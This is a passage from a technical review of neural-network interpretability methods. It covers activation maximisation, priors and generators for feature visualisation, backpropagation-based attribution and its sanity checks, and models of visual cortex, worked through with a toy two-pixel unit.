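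Zhou and colleagues also object to single maxima because, in a space with many dimensions, the point where a distribution is highest can be quite unlike its typical samples. For example, if 784 pixels each vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable image is blank, but a typical image has a length of about 28. A search for one best image can therefore find an input unlike anything a sampler would produce.

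They tested their method on the vision model DINOv3, using features learned from its activations instead of single neurons. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many small steps, served as p(x), and at each step they nudged the image along the gradient of the feature's activation. For 100 randomly chosen features, four people and two AI models rated how clearly the images in sets of four shared a concept, on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had produced them. The people's ratings averaged 2.92 for the new method, 1.92 for a recent form of activation maximisation, and 1.95 for a method that steers a diffusion model through text prompts.

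These ratings measure how readable the images are, but they can't establish that the feature computes the concept people saw. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may hide unnatural patterns that the model responds to. Their method also takes more time and memory than a direct search.

### Vision transformers

Activation maximisation needs only a gradient, so it carried over to vision transformers, which split an image into patches and combine information across all of them. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) applied one procedure to three convolutional networks and the transformer ViT-B/16, with 1,000 steps per image. Because a transformer has no convolutional channels, Zhu and Cangelosi chose one dimension of a layer's hidden state, which has a value at every patch, and combined those values into a single number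 to maximise.

For units that represent a class of object, they maximised the activation before the softmax, the function that turns the activations of all the classes into probabilities. A class can reach a high probability because the other classes have low activations, so maximising the probability would not necessarily raise the chosen unit's activation. All four networks produced red and black spots for "ladybug". MobileNet, the smallest, tended to repeat the object across the image, while the transformer gave more diffuse pictures without clear boundaries. The transformer's pictures showed fine dots and stripes in the first two layers and complex patterns organised across the whole image by the fifth.

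Those networks differ in architecture and size, so it is hard to say why their pictures differ. *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (Ramtoula, Lajoie et al., 2025) shows pictures for randomly chosen neurons from five transformers that share the ViT-B architecture but were trained differently. Early layers usually showed simple patterns in all five. In later layers, neurons in CLIP, which was trained to match images with text, appeared to respond to recognisable things, while those in DINOv2 appeared to respond to complex abstract shapes. Later neurons in the other three, including one trained to fill in missing patches, seemed more sensitive to textures. This supports the 2009 observation that networks with different training learn different features, although these descriptions are also based on looking at the pictures.

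Researchers also use the method on units that a second network defines. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a convolutional network for images of patients' neurons, then searched for images that maximise each of the autoencoder's features. The gradient passes through both networks.

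### Models of visual cortex

Because neuroscientists can't compute a gradient through a living brain, they first train a network to predict how recorded cells respond to images, then run the search on that network. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes such models as differentiable surrogates for the cells, and keeps only the models that predict well enough. In monkeys, this left 438 neurons from the primary visual cortex (V1), 84% of those recorded, but only 205 from the higher area V4, or 52%.

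Researchers can then show the resulting images to the animal, a test that isn't available for artificial networks. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) showed mice 5,100 natural images while recording from thousands of neurons in V1. They trained convolutional networks on the responses overnight and searched for each chosen neuron's most exciting input. The next day they showed these images to the mice while recording from the same neurons.

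They also addressed units that have more than one preferred input. Starting from the most exciting input, they searched for 20 images that were as different from each other as possible but each reached at least 85% of the maximum predicted activation. They first tried this on simulated cells with known behaviour. For a simple cell, which responds to bands in one exact position, the 20 images were alike. For a complex cell, the images showed bands in different positions, just as the same kind of search on the two-pixel unit would return both (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Searching explicitly for different images reveals this variety more reliably than relying on random starts.

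Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the most exciting input, a little below the predicted 85%. Ding and colleagues also repeated the specificity check from 2009 on 61 neurons in one mouse, and the neurons responded more to their own images than to those made for other neurons. This time the result was not guaranteed, because the images were generated using the model but tested on real neurons. Many neurons required a fixed pattern in one part of their visual field, but almost any section of a certain texture worked in another part. A single preferred image could not have revealed this combination.

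*MEIcoder* (Sobotka, Baroni and Antolík, 2025) used preferred inputs to reconstruct the images that an animal had seen. Its search resets each image to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.15 after every step, which fixes the image's length much as the 2009 method does. Generating images for all of the more than 7,000 neurons in a dataset took 55 minutes. A decoder then combined these images according to the neurons' responses. On one mouse dataset, replacing the preferred inputs with linear filters lowered the similarity between the reconstructions and the real images from 0.400 to 0.364, on a scale where 1 means identical. The preferred inputs therefore contained useful information that the linear filters missed, although the gain was modest.

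Several groups apply the same idea to human brain scans, targeting a small volume of tissue or a whole region instead of a neuron. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* maximises the activity of model units that each imitate one voxel, the smallest volume a scan can resolve. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, report that their generated images reliably activate the targeted regions in both low-level and high-level visual areas.

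Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, used a model of brain responses built on a video transformer to search for still images predicted to excite one of seven regions more than the rest of the cortex. For each region, five random starts gave the same general kind of image. Images for V1 contained dense fields of small edges, and those for V4 contained larger curves. Images for the fusiform face area had features resembling eyes, noses and mouths. For an area that responds to places, the search produced only straight lines, with no recognisable scene. The image made for V3 was predicted to excite V4 more than V3.

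The face result calls for some caution because one of the five face images displayed is a replacement, the clearest face the procedure had produced. The model predicted a response of 0.339 to the best face image from the main experiment, about four times the 0.080 it predicted for a photograph of a real face. Bladon and Bent conclude that the search finds exaggerated stimuli instead of typical examples. Because both responses are model predictions, the comparison leaves open whether the face area in a real brain would respond more strongly to the artificial image.

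## Tracing one response back through the network

A search for a unit's preferred input usually starts from noise and may end at an image that the network will never receive. Often, researchers instead want to know which parts of a particular photograph made a unit respond strongly. Several methods run the network forward once on that photograph, then work back layer by layer from the unit to the pixels.

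### An exact filter for one input

In a ReLU network, part of the answer is exact. For any given input, each ReLU is either on or off, so it acts as multiplication by 1 or by 0. For a second-layer unit, before its own nonlinearity, the whole computation becomes

y = vᵀM(Wx + b) + c = (vᵀMW)·x + (vᵀMb + c).

As before, W holds the first-layer filters, v holds the unit's weights, and b and c are the biases of the two layers. The mask M is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each ReLU that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The row vector vᵀMW is the gradient, so the activation is affine, meaning that it equals the gradient times the input plus a constant. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) write the gradient of a deeper network as a longer product of the same kind, with one weight matrix and one mask for each layer.

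The constant comes entirely from the biases. In a ReLU network without biases it is zero, and Montavon and colleagues point out that multiplying each pixel by its entry in the gradient then divides the activation exactly among the pixels. At the input (3, 1), the two-pixel unit has an activation of 2 and a gradient of (1, −1), so the pixel scores are 3 and −1, which add up to 2. If the unit were ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1), its activation would be 1, but the scores would still add up to 2 because they don't include the bias of −1.

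The gradient is therefore a filter, and we can display it like one from the first layer. It predicts the unit's activation for every input that turns on the same ReLUs. For the two-pixel unit at (3, 1), these are all the inputs whose first pixel is brighter than the second.

The filter's prediction can fail as soon as a ReLU switches on or off. If we set the first pixel to 0, the filter predicts an activation of 0 − 1 = −1, but the true activation is 1 because the opposite ReLU has switched on. A large network has many thousands of ReLUs, and a visible change to a photograph is likely to switch some of them.

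Multiplying the gradient by the input also implicitly chooses a black image as the baseline for comparison. At (13, 11) the two-pixel unit has the same activation and gradient as at (3, 1), but the scores are now 13 and −11 because the brighter image is further from black. A method called integrated gradients makes the baseline an explicit choice. It multiplies the difference between the input and the baseline by the average gradient along the straight line between them. For the input (3, 1), the baseline (1, 1) gives scores of 2 and 0, while the baseline (3, 3) gives 0 and 2. Both results are correct, since either darkening the first pixel or brightening the second can remove the difference between the pixels.

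### Three rules for going back through a ReLU

Gradients of deep networks often look like noise, so researchers have changed the backward pass to get clearer pictures. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced the deconvolutional network for this purpose in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. It sets every activation in a layer to zero except the one under study, then sends that value down through the same filters in reverse. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) proposed guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity*, combining the deconvolution rule with the ordinary gradient.

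All three methods multiply the signal by the weights and add up the results at each layer. They differ only in when a ReLU lets the signal through.

| Method | A ReLU passes the signal back if | Two-pixel unit at (3, 1) | ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | it was on in the forward computation | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Deconvolution | the signal from above is positive | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
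| Guided backpropagation | both conditions hold | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |

In the two-pixel unit, both first-layer units receive a signal of 1 from above, because both weights are 1. Only the unit with the filter (1, −1) was on, so the gradient and guided backpropagation pass only its signal and produce the picture (1, −1). The deconvolution rule ignores which ReLU was on and passes both signals because they are positive, so the two opposite filters cancel.

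This is the same blank picture that the sum of filters gave. For any second-layer unit without pooling below it, the deconvolution picture is the same for every image. It is the sum of the first-layer filters, leaving out those with negative weights. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the picture depends on the image through max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. The forward pass records the position of each maximum in what they call a switch, and the backward pass sends the signal to that position. The gradient goes back through max-pooling in the same way.

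The last column of the table shows what the two newer rules lose. Wherever the first pixel is brighter and neither is negative, ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) and the two-pixel unit compute the same function, so their gradients agree. Guided backpropagation, however, gives (1, −1) for the two-pixel unit and (1, 0) for ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), because in the latter it drops the negative signal through which the second pixel lowers the activation. A guided picture therefore depends on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself.

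### Pictures of hidden units

Zeiler and Fergus applied their method to a convolutional classifier trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. A feature map contains one filter's activations at every position in the image. For each map, they took the nine strongest activations across the validation images and traced each one back separately to show how much the pattern could vary. One map in the fifth layer responded to patches that seemed to have little in common. The traced pictures showed the grass in the background rather than the objects in front of it.

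They also checked the traced pictures against the unit's behaviour. They moved a grey square across three test images and, at each position, recorded the total activation of the strongest fifth-layer feature map. The activation dropped sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the traced picture. This is direct evidence about hidden units that does not depend on any backward rule. But it supports the picture's location much more than its details, since a plain crop of the same region would have passed the same test.

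The pictures also helped improve an earlier classifier. Those of its first two layers showed that its filters covered few middle frequencies and that the second layer contained artefacts from sampling the image too coarsely. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and the spacing between them from 4 pixels to 2, and classification improved.

Springenberg and colleagues changed the rule for a different reason. Their network had no pooling layers and so had no switches. Deconvolution gave clear patterns for the first three layers but no sharp, recognisable structure higher up. They suggest that higher units respond to such varied images that no single pattern can represent them all, so a useful picture has to depend on a particular image. Guided backpropagation makes the picture depend on the image by using the record of which ReLUs were on.

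To compare the methods fairly, the researchers replaced the wide filter spacing in the trained network with max-pooling. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches. Because the network hadn't been trained with this pooling, they repeated the comparison on one that had, and guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures than deconvolution. But they judged the pictures by sharpness and recognisability, which later work showed can be badly misleading.

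### Dividing up the activation

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the activation among the units in the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below it, and so on down to the pixels. Montavon and colleagues compare this to current in an electrical circuit, where whatever enters a node must leave it. The pixel scores therefore add up to the activation, which is not true of deconvolution or guided backpropagation.

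The simplest rule gives each input a share in proportion to its term in the weighted sum. At (3, 1), the two-pixel unit passes its whole activation of 2 back to the first-layer unit that is on. The first pixel contributes 3 to that unit's weighted sum and the second contributes −1, so these are the pixels' scores. In ReLU networks without biases, this rule always gives the same result as gradient times input.

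Other rules treat positive and negative terms separately:

R = α × (share among the positive terms) − β × (share among the negative terms), with α − β = 1,

where each share is a fraction of the relevance arriving from above. With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive terms count, and the two-pixel unit's scores are (2, 0). With α = 2 and β = 1, they are (4, −2). Montavon and colleagues also list a rule for first layers with unrestricted inputs, which divides in proportion to the squared weights and gives (1, 1). All of these add up to 2, so conservation alone doesn't settle which pixel gets the credit.

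They favour the positive-only rule partly because it gives similar explanations for similar inputs. Their example is a network that computes max(x₁, x₂) by adding the two ReLUs of the two-pixel unit and a third, ReLU(x₁ + x₂), each with a weight of 0.5. The network outputs 3 for both (3, 2.99) and (2.99, 3), but gradient times input gives (3, 0) for the first and (0, 3) for the second. The positive-only rule gives (1.505, 1.495) and (1.495, 1.505). For the same reason, they recommend dividing relevance at a pooling layer in proportion to the activations in the neighbourhood. The original method sent all the relevance to the largest activation, so a tiny change could move it to another position.

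Montavon and colleagues also blacked out patches of a handwritten digit, starting with those each method ranked highest. The classifier's score fell faster with relevance propagation than with the gradient or gradient times input, although they note that the result depends partly on how one removes pixels.

### How an untrained network can produce a clear picture

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue that guided backpropagation's pictures look clear because they partly reproduce the input image. Their argument starts with an untrained network that has one convolutional layer with random filters, a ReLU, and a layer of random output weights.

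A random filter w is as likely to point towards an image patch p as away from it. But a filter is on only when w·p is positive, so the filters that are on point towards p on average. Guided backpropagation keeps only the filters that are on and have a positive output weight. When it adds up many of them, their random parts average out, leaving a multiple of p. The same happens at every position, so guided backpropagation reproduces the image whichever output it starts from.

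The gradient also uses only the filters that are on, but about half of their output weights are negative, so the contributions cancel on average and leave noise. Deconvolution uses only positive weights, but it includes the filters that are off, which point away from p, so the result is also noise. With max-pooling, the switches mostly select filters that are on, so deconvolution reproduces the image too, though never perfectly.

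Experiments with random weights matched the theory. In a convolutional network with 256 random filters, only guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, and adding max-pooling made the cat appear in the deconvolution picture as well. Small filters are essential because the random parts average out with fewer of them. A network with 70,000 hidden units that each received the whole image gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with only 64 filters.

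Trained weights are not random, so the theory applies to them less directly. Nie and colleagues tested the trained classifier VGG-16 on 10,000 images. For each image, they chose two random classes and measured the distance between the pictures each method produced for them. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for the other two methods. They also changed a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. This changed the gradient a great deal but hardly affected the guided and deconvolution pictures. They conclude that the trained convolutional layers filter out patches without certain patterns, such as edges, and that the modified rules reproduce whatever remains.

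The evidence is weaker for hidden units. Nie and colleagues argue that guided backpropagation gives nearly the same picture for any two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer, because the weights of two randomly chosen units had very similar histograms. But a histogram doesn't show which weight belongs to which connection, so two units with the same histogram could have their few strong weights on different connections, and their pictures would then differ. The averaging argument is most convincing for units with many weak connections, and less so for a convolutional unit dominated by a few strong ones. However, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier finding by Mahendran and Vedaldi that some backward methods discriminate poorly between neurons.

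### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues turned the suspicion into a general test. If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of the classifier Inception v3 with random numbers, one block at a time, starting at the output, until all 17 blocks were random. After each step they compared the new heatmap with the original. They also randomised single layers and repeated the tests on smaller networks that classify digits and clothing.

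The plain gradient changed substantially, but guided backpropagation hardly changed, even when the whole network was random. For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random, but a person could still make out the bird in the picture. The bird remained visible because of the input itself. For example, in a digit image with a black background, gradient times input is 0 at every background pixel, whatever the gradient is, so the digit's outline survives.

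Another test used networks trained on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant. Some of its pictures also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no neural network.

The architecture can produce edges too. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies a single 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. Away from the border, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of nine neighbouring ReLUs are on. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform area, so the gradient there is constant and edges stand out. A method that passes the tests may therefore still highlight edges for reasons unrelated to training.

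Sixt and colleagues extended the test to relevance propagation and found that the common versions failed it. The positive-only rule multiplies one matrix of non-negative numbers per layer, and a long product of such matrices tends to lose information about where the relevance started. Suppose there are two units, and at each layer each unit keeps 0.6 of its relevance and passes 0.4 to the other. After three layers, relevance that started entirely at the first unit is split (0.504, 0.496), and relevance that started entirely at the second is split (0.496, 0.504), so the two resulting pictures are almost the same.

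On an image containing a cat and a dog, the positive-only rule gave VGG-16's "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" outputs nearly the same heatmap. Most other modified rules failed too. The exceptions were DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative contributions affect each other, and the simple proportional rule, which behaves like the gradient.

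### What randomisation leaves unchanged

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, reply that a method can fail these tests for good reasons and pass them for bad ones. A common measure of the similarity between two heatmaps, SSIM, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within a patch of each map, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two maps of independent noise have a covariance of zero, so this factor is close to zero too. Pure noise therefore passes almost perfectly. The gradient of a ReLU network resembles noise, which may account for part of its good result.

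Randomising the top of a network also leaves the lower layers intact. If these do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so a faithful heatmap must give the lake a low score both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised the layers of VGG-16 above layer 12. Relevance propagation still marked many of the same contours and left the lake and grass blank. A heatmap of the total activation at layer 12 had much the same structure.

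The two-pixel unit is an extreme example. If we replace its two second-layer weights with random numbers v₁ and v₂, the gradient at (3, 1) becomes v₁ × (1, −1), because only one first-layer unit is on there. This differs from the original gradient only in strength and possibly sign. A test that compares absolute values after rescaling would count the gradient as a failure, even though it is exactly right for both sets of weights.

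Binder and colleagues also covered parts of images with blurred patches and measured how well each heatmap predicted the effect on the class score. On this test, guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This can be consistent with Nie and colleagues' findings, because in a photograph with one main object, a method that reproduces the object's edges regardless of class will mark regions that matter to the correct class. Such a method would still be of little use for telling two classes, or two hidden units, apart.

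The task also affects the outcome. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object and gave visibly different pictures for a random network, so the test gave no reason to prefer either. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) largely reproduced the original pattern, in which methods that leave the gradient unmodified produce different maps when the network is randomised. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation fell close to zero once the last layer was random.

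Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises an image classifier from the deepest layers down and treats low similarity between the heatmaps before and after as evidence that the original heatmaps show what the model uses. Given Binder and colleagues' result about noise, low similarity is at best a necessary condition for this.

### Testing the trace of a hidden unit

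Most of these experiments start from a class output. A hidden unit's activation doesn't depend on the layers above it, so randomising from the output downwards would have no effect at first. For a hidden unit, the test has to start with the unit's own incoming weights.

A more informative comparison keeps the trained weights and traces two units in the same layer back from the same image. If the units compute different things but their pictures agree, the method is showing something about the image or the lower layers. In their main measurement, which is similar, Sixt and colleagues placed random relevance values at a chosen hidden layer, sent them back, and measured how quickly the results came to point in the same direction. In VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the results converged towards a single direction for every modified backpropagation method they analysed except DeepLIFT. Large values of α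 and β prevented this in relevance propagation, but made the heatmaps noisy. The convergence increases with the number of layers the signal passes through, so it should affect traces of units near the input less than traces of class outputs.

Covering parts of the image, as Zeiler and Fergus did, tests a hidden unit without a backward pass. The result depends on the fill value. If we cover the first pixel of (3, 1) with black, the two-pixel unit's activation falls from 2 to 1, and if we use a grey that matches the second pixel, it falls to 0. Covering the second pixel instead raises the activation to 3 if the fill is black and lowers it to 0 if the fill is 3. Trying several fill values shows that the unit activates only when the pixels differ, which a single black patch would not have revealed.

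## Keeping the search among natural images

Unlike a trace, activation maximisation isn't tied to a real photograph. Fixing the length of the image was enough to give readable pictures for digits and small patches, but it usually isn't for full-sized photographs. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) report that the resulting images typically have extreme pixel values, regular patterns of very fine detail, and copies of one motif without any overall arrangement.

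### Why large images fill with fine noise

The large number of pixels is part of the reason. The network that Yosinski and colleagues studied takes colour images of 227 by 227 pixels, so each image consists of 154,587 numbers. If the gradient has a size of 0.001 for each number, then changing every number by 0.01 in the direction that helps will raise the activation by 154,587 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1.5. On a greyscale digit of 28 by 28 pixels, the same changes would add less than 0.01. In a large image, the search can therefore raise the activation a lot through changes that are too small to see individually and form no recognisable shape.

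Yosinski and colleagues suggest that the patterns are so fine because coarse patterns are stronger than fine ones in photographs. In the networks they measured, the five first-layer edge filters with the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, and the five with the finest had 5.4. For both kinds to affect a second-layer unit equally, the weights from the fine filters would have to be about 17 times as large. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so it changes the fine patterns most.

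For example, a unit might compute a + 17b, where a and b are the responses of a coarse and a fine filter that are perpendicular and have length 1. Among images of a fixed length, the one that activates the unit most is proportional to the coarse filter plus 17 times the fine one. The fine filter accounts for 289/290 of that image's squared length, so the coarse filter is practically invisible in it, even though the two filters contribute about equally to the unit's activation on photographs.

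Yosinski and colleagues call this hypothesis tentative, partly because it assumes that a filter's average activation represents its whole range of activations. Whatever the cause, the search does find an image that activates the unit strongly, but the unit will hardly ever receive such a noisy image.

### A penalty acts as a prior

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty R(x) that is large for unnatural images, and search for the input that maximises

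s(x) − λR(x),

where s(x) is the unit's activation and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Zhou and colleagues point out that this finds the mode, or most probable image, of the distribution

π(x) ∝ exp(s(x) − λR(x)).

The logarithm of π(x) is s(x) − λR(x) minus a constant, and taking logarithms doesn't change which image is the maximum, so the same image maximises π(x) and s(x) − λR(x). Dividing s(x) − λR(x) by λ doesn't change the maximum either, so that image also maximises p(x) exp(βs(x)), where β = 1/λ and p(x) ∝ exp(−R(x)) is the prior that the penalty implies.

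If R(x) is half the squared length of the image, p(x) treats every pixel as an independent draw from a normal distribution centred on 0. This prior makes extreme pixel values unlikely but contains no information about how pixels are related. A smoothness penalty adds some of that information. For two neighbouring pixels, it could be R(x) = (x₁ − x₂)², which makes similar values more probable.

Any such prior can distort the picture. With this smoothness penalty, the search for the two-pixel unit maximises |x₁ − x₂| − λ(x₁ − x₂)², which is largest when the pixels differ by 1/(2λ). That difference is 0.5 at λ = 1 but only 0.1 at λ = 5. A strong penalty therefore produces an almost uniform grey picture, even though the unit detects differences.

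### Smoothing, clipping and shifting the image

Yosinski and colleagues don't subtract a penalty. After each step along the gradient, they apply an operation r that makes the image slightly more regular:

x ← r(x + η∇s(x)).

They use four such operations:

- Decay multiplies every pixel value by a number slightly below 1, which prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating.
- Gaussian blur removes fine detail, and applying it every few steps saves computation.
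- Norm clipping sets the weakest pixels to zero, so that areas the unit hardly needs stay blank.
- Contribution clipping sets pixels to zero if they contribute little to the activation. Removing each pixel in turn would be too slow, so they estimate its contribution by multiplying its value by its gradient.

The operations work better in combination, but it is not obvious how strong each should be. The researchers tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that complemented each other. For the unit that represents the class "gorilla", one combination gave mostly coarse patterns, another fine ones, and a third only a few important regions. These differences come entirely from the settings, since the unit was the same. The researchers preferred one combination for general use but recommend looking at all four.

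Another remedy is to transform the image at random. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shift, rotate or rescale it slightly before each step, so that a pattern has to activate the unit in several versions. This suppresses fine detail. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum with a striped filter, and we shift the image by −1, 0 or 1 pixels at random. If the stripes repeat every 2 pixels, a one-pixel shift swaps light and dark and reverses the sign of the response, so the average over the three positions is −1/3 of the original response. With stripes that repeat every 40 pixels, the average is still 99% of the original.

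Like a prior, each of these remedies favours some images over others for reasons other than how strongly they activate the unit. But not all of them are priors in the strict sense. Yosinski and colleagues note that an operation r need not correspond to any penalty R. Contribution clipping depends on the unit as well as the image, and random shifts replace the unit's activation with an average over several positions.

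### Fixing the strength of each frequency

One can also control fine detail directly. Every image is a sum of waves of brightness, from coarse to fine, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). Magnitude constrained optimization (MACO), which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2023, sets the magnitudes to typical values for natural images and searches only over the phases. Fine waves are weak in photographs, so they stay weak in the picture, and there is no penalty strength to choose.

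This prior tightly constrains the magnitudes but doesn't favour any particular phases. Most combinations of phases look like clouds, because edges and objects appear only where the crests of many waves coincide. Any recognisable shape must therefore come from the unit.

The search fails for the two-pixel unit because the unit measures exactly the quantity that the method holds fixed. A two-pixel image has only two waves, with magnitudes |x₁ + x₂| and |x₁ − x₂|, and their phases are plus or minus signs. If we fix the magnitudes at 1.2 and 0.4, the only possible images are (0.8, 0.4), (0.4, 0.8) and their negatives. All four give the unit an activation of 0.4, so the search cannot increase it. A unit that responds to the overall strength of a texture would have a milder form of the same problem.

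### Searching a generator's code

Handmade rules capture only simple properties of photographs. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, instead used an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. They kept both networks fixed and searched for the code c that maximises

s(G(c)) − λ||c||,

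where G(c) is the generated image. At each step, the gradient passes from the unit back to the image and then on through the generator to the code.

Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained the generator to reconstruct photographs from their activations in one layer of CaffeNet, an image classifier. Training rewarded images whose pixels and features were close to the original's and that another network could not distinguish from real ones. Nguyen and colleagues also restricted each entry of the code to between 0 and three standard deviations of its values on real images, which improved the pictures considerably.

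Codes from convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, while codes from the later, fully connected layers produced images with a coherent overall arrangement. The researchers suggest that each entry in a convolutional code controls only a small area, so the search has to adjust many areas separately, and nothing determines whether the image contains one robin or four.

A generator acts as a hard constraint because any image it cannot produce has zero probability, however strongly that image would activate the unit. Suppose the generator had learned from photographs in which light always falls from the left, so that it never makes the second pixel brighter than the first. The search for the two-pixel unit would then return (1, 0) and never (0, 1), whatever code it started from.

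Apart from this restriction, the generator doesn't define how probable each image is. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe it as almost a generative model, with no natural way to draw samples.

The generator also worked well for a network with a similar architecture that classifies scenes instead of objects. It worked less well for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, two classifiers with different architectures. The cause might be a mismatch between these networks and the generator, or the gradient might degrade as it passes through deeper networks. So worse pictures from one network don't necessarily mean that its units are harder to interpret.

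### From one image to many

A search returns a single image from the distribution p(x) exp(βs(x)). Adding noise to the search turns it into a sampler. With small steps of size ε, the rule is

x ← x + ε∇[log p(x) + βs(x)] + √(2ε) z,

where each entry of z is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. Without the last term, x climbs to a mode. With it, x keeps moving, and over a long run each region of input space appears in proportion to its probability. Statisticians call this Langevin sampling, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo.

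Plug and play generative networks, introduced in 2017, combined a trained image generator with this kind of sampling. In *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron*, Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2020) say that these networks produce more varied and realistic images than earlier methods, but that the variety is still limited and the sampling is very slow. They also object that users cannot choose how strongly the images activate the neuron. Real images rarely produce extreme activations, so images that do may not show what the neuron does in practice.

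Their alternative samples the unit's inverse set, which contains all natural-looking images that give the unit an activation between two chosen values. They use the 2016 generator to search for images that fall in this range but differ from each other as much as possible. They measure how much images differ by comparing their features in the early layers of a network, because pixel distances are too sensitive to small changes.

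The two-pixel unit shows why variety helps. If pixels lie between 0 and 1 and the activation must lie between 0.6 and 0.7, the inverse set consists of two thin strips, one on each side of the line x₁ = x₂. A pair of points as far apart as possible, such as (0.7, 0) and (0.3, 1), has one point in each strip, so two samples are enough to show that either pixel can be the brighter one.

For a large network, Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán first find 10 images in the required range, which takes about four minutes on one graphics processor, then move through the range to collect 490 more. They illustrate the method with CaffeNet's unit for "volcano". The images showed volcanoes at both low and high activations, but those at high activations had more lava and smoke, so a search for the maximum would have shown only the most dramatic eruptions.

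This method deliberately spreads out its samples, so it can't show how common each kind of image is. A pattern that makes up 1% of the natural images in the range might fill half the display.

### The closest distribution with a given activation

Zhou and colleagues' method keeps the proportions of the prior as far as possible. Unless the distribution of natural images, p(x), already reaches the required average activation m, the method aims to sample from

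q_β(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x))/Z, with Z = Σ p(x) exp(βs(x)),

where the sum runs over all images (for continuous pixel values, it becomes an integral). Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β takes the value that gives an average activation of exactly m.

To see why no distribution with an average activation of at least m is closer to p, compare q_β with any such candidate q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and p splits into three parts:

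KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + β × (average activation under q) − log Z.

The first part is never negative and is zero only if q equals q_β. The second is at least βm, because every candidate must reach the required average. Every candidate therefore has a divergence of at least βm − log Z, and q_β has that value. The average activation under q_β increases with β as long as the activation varies among the samples, so only one β gives the required average m.

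If the two-pixel unit's four images (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are equally common, and the required average activation is 0.9, then β = log 9 ≈ 2.2. The images (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a probability of 0.45, the other two each have 0.05, and the divergence from p is 0.37. A distribution that gave (1, 0) a probability of 0.9 and left out (0, 1) would have the same average activation, but its divergence would be 0.99, so it would be further from p than necessary.

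Clamped sampling from a deep belief net (DBN) also multiplies a prior by the unit's response, but that response, p(h = 1 | x), can't exceed 1, while exp(βs(x)) keeps growing with s(x). Suppose the unit's activation before the sigmoid, a, is 6 for one image and 2 for another. Clamping multiplies the prior odds of the first image over the second by only 1.13, while the exponential formula, with s = a and β = 1, multiplies them by 55. When a is strongly negative, the sigmoid is nearly exponential, so the two methods almost agree.

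Clamped samples therefore come mostly from images that are sufficient to switch the unit on, while a large β favours those that activate it most strongly. In a DBN, the unit also helps define the prior p(x), so a badly trained model distorts both factors, whereas a diffusion prior is a separate model that one can replace without changing the unit.

Zhou and colleagues also compare the formula with a strict threshold, which keeps only images above a certain activation. The distribution closest to p that meets this threshold is p restricted to those images. If high activations are rare, most of these images may lie just above the threshold, so raising it slightly can exclude many of them. The distribution given by the exponential formula changes smoothly instead.

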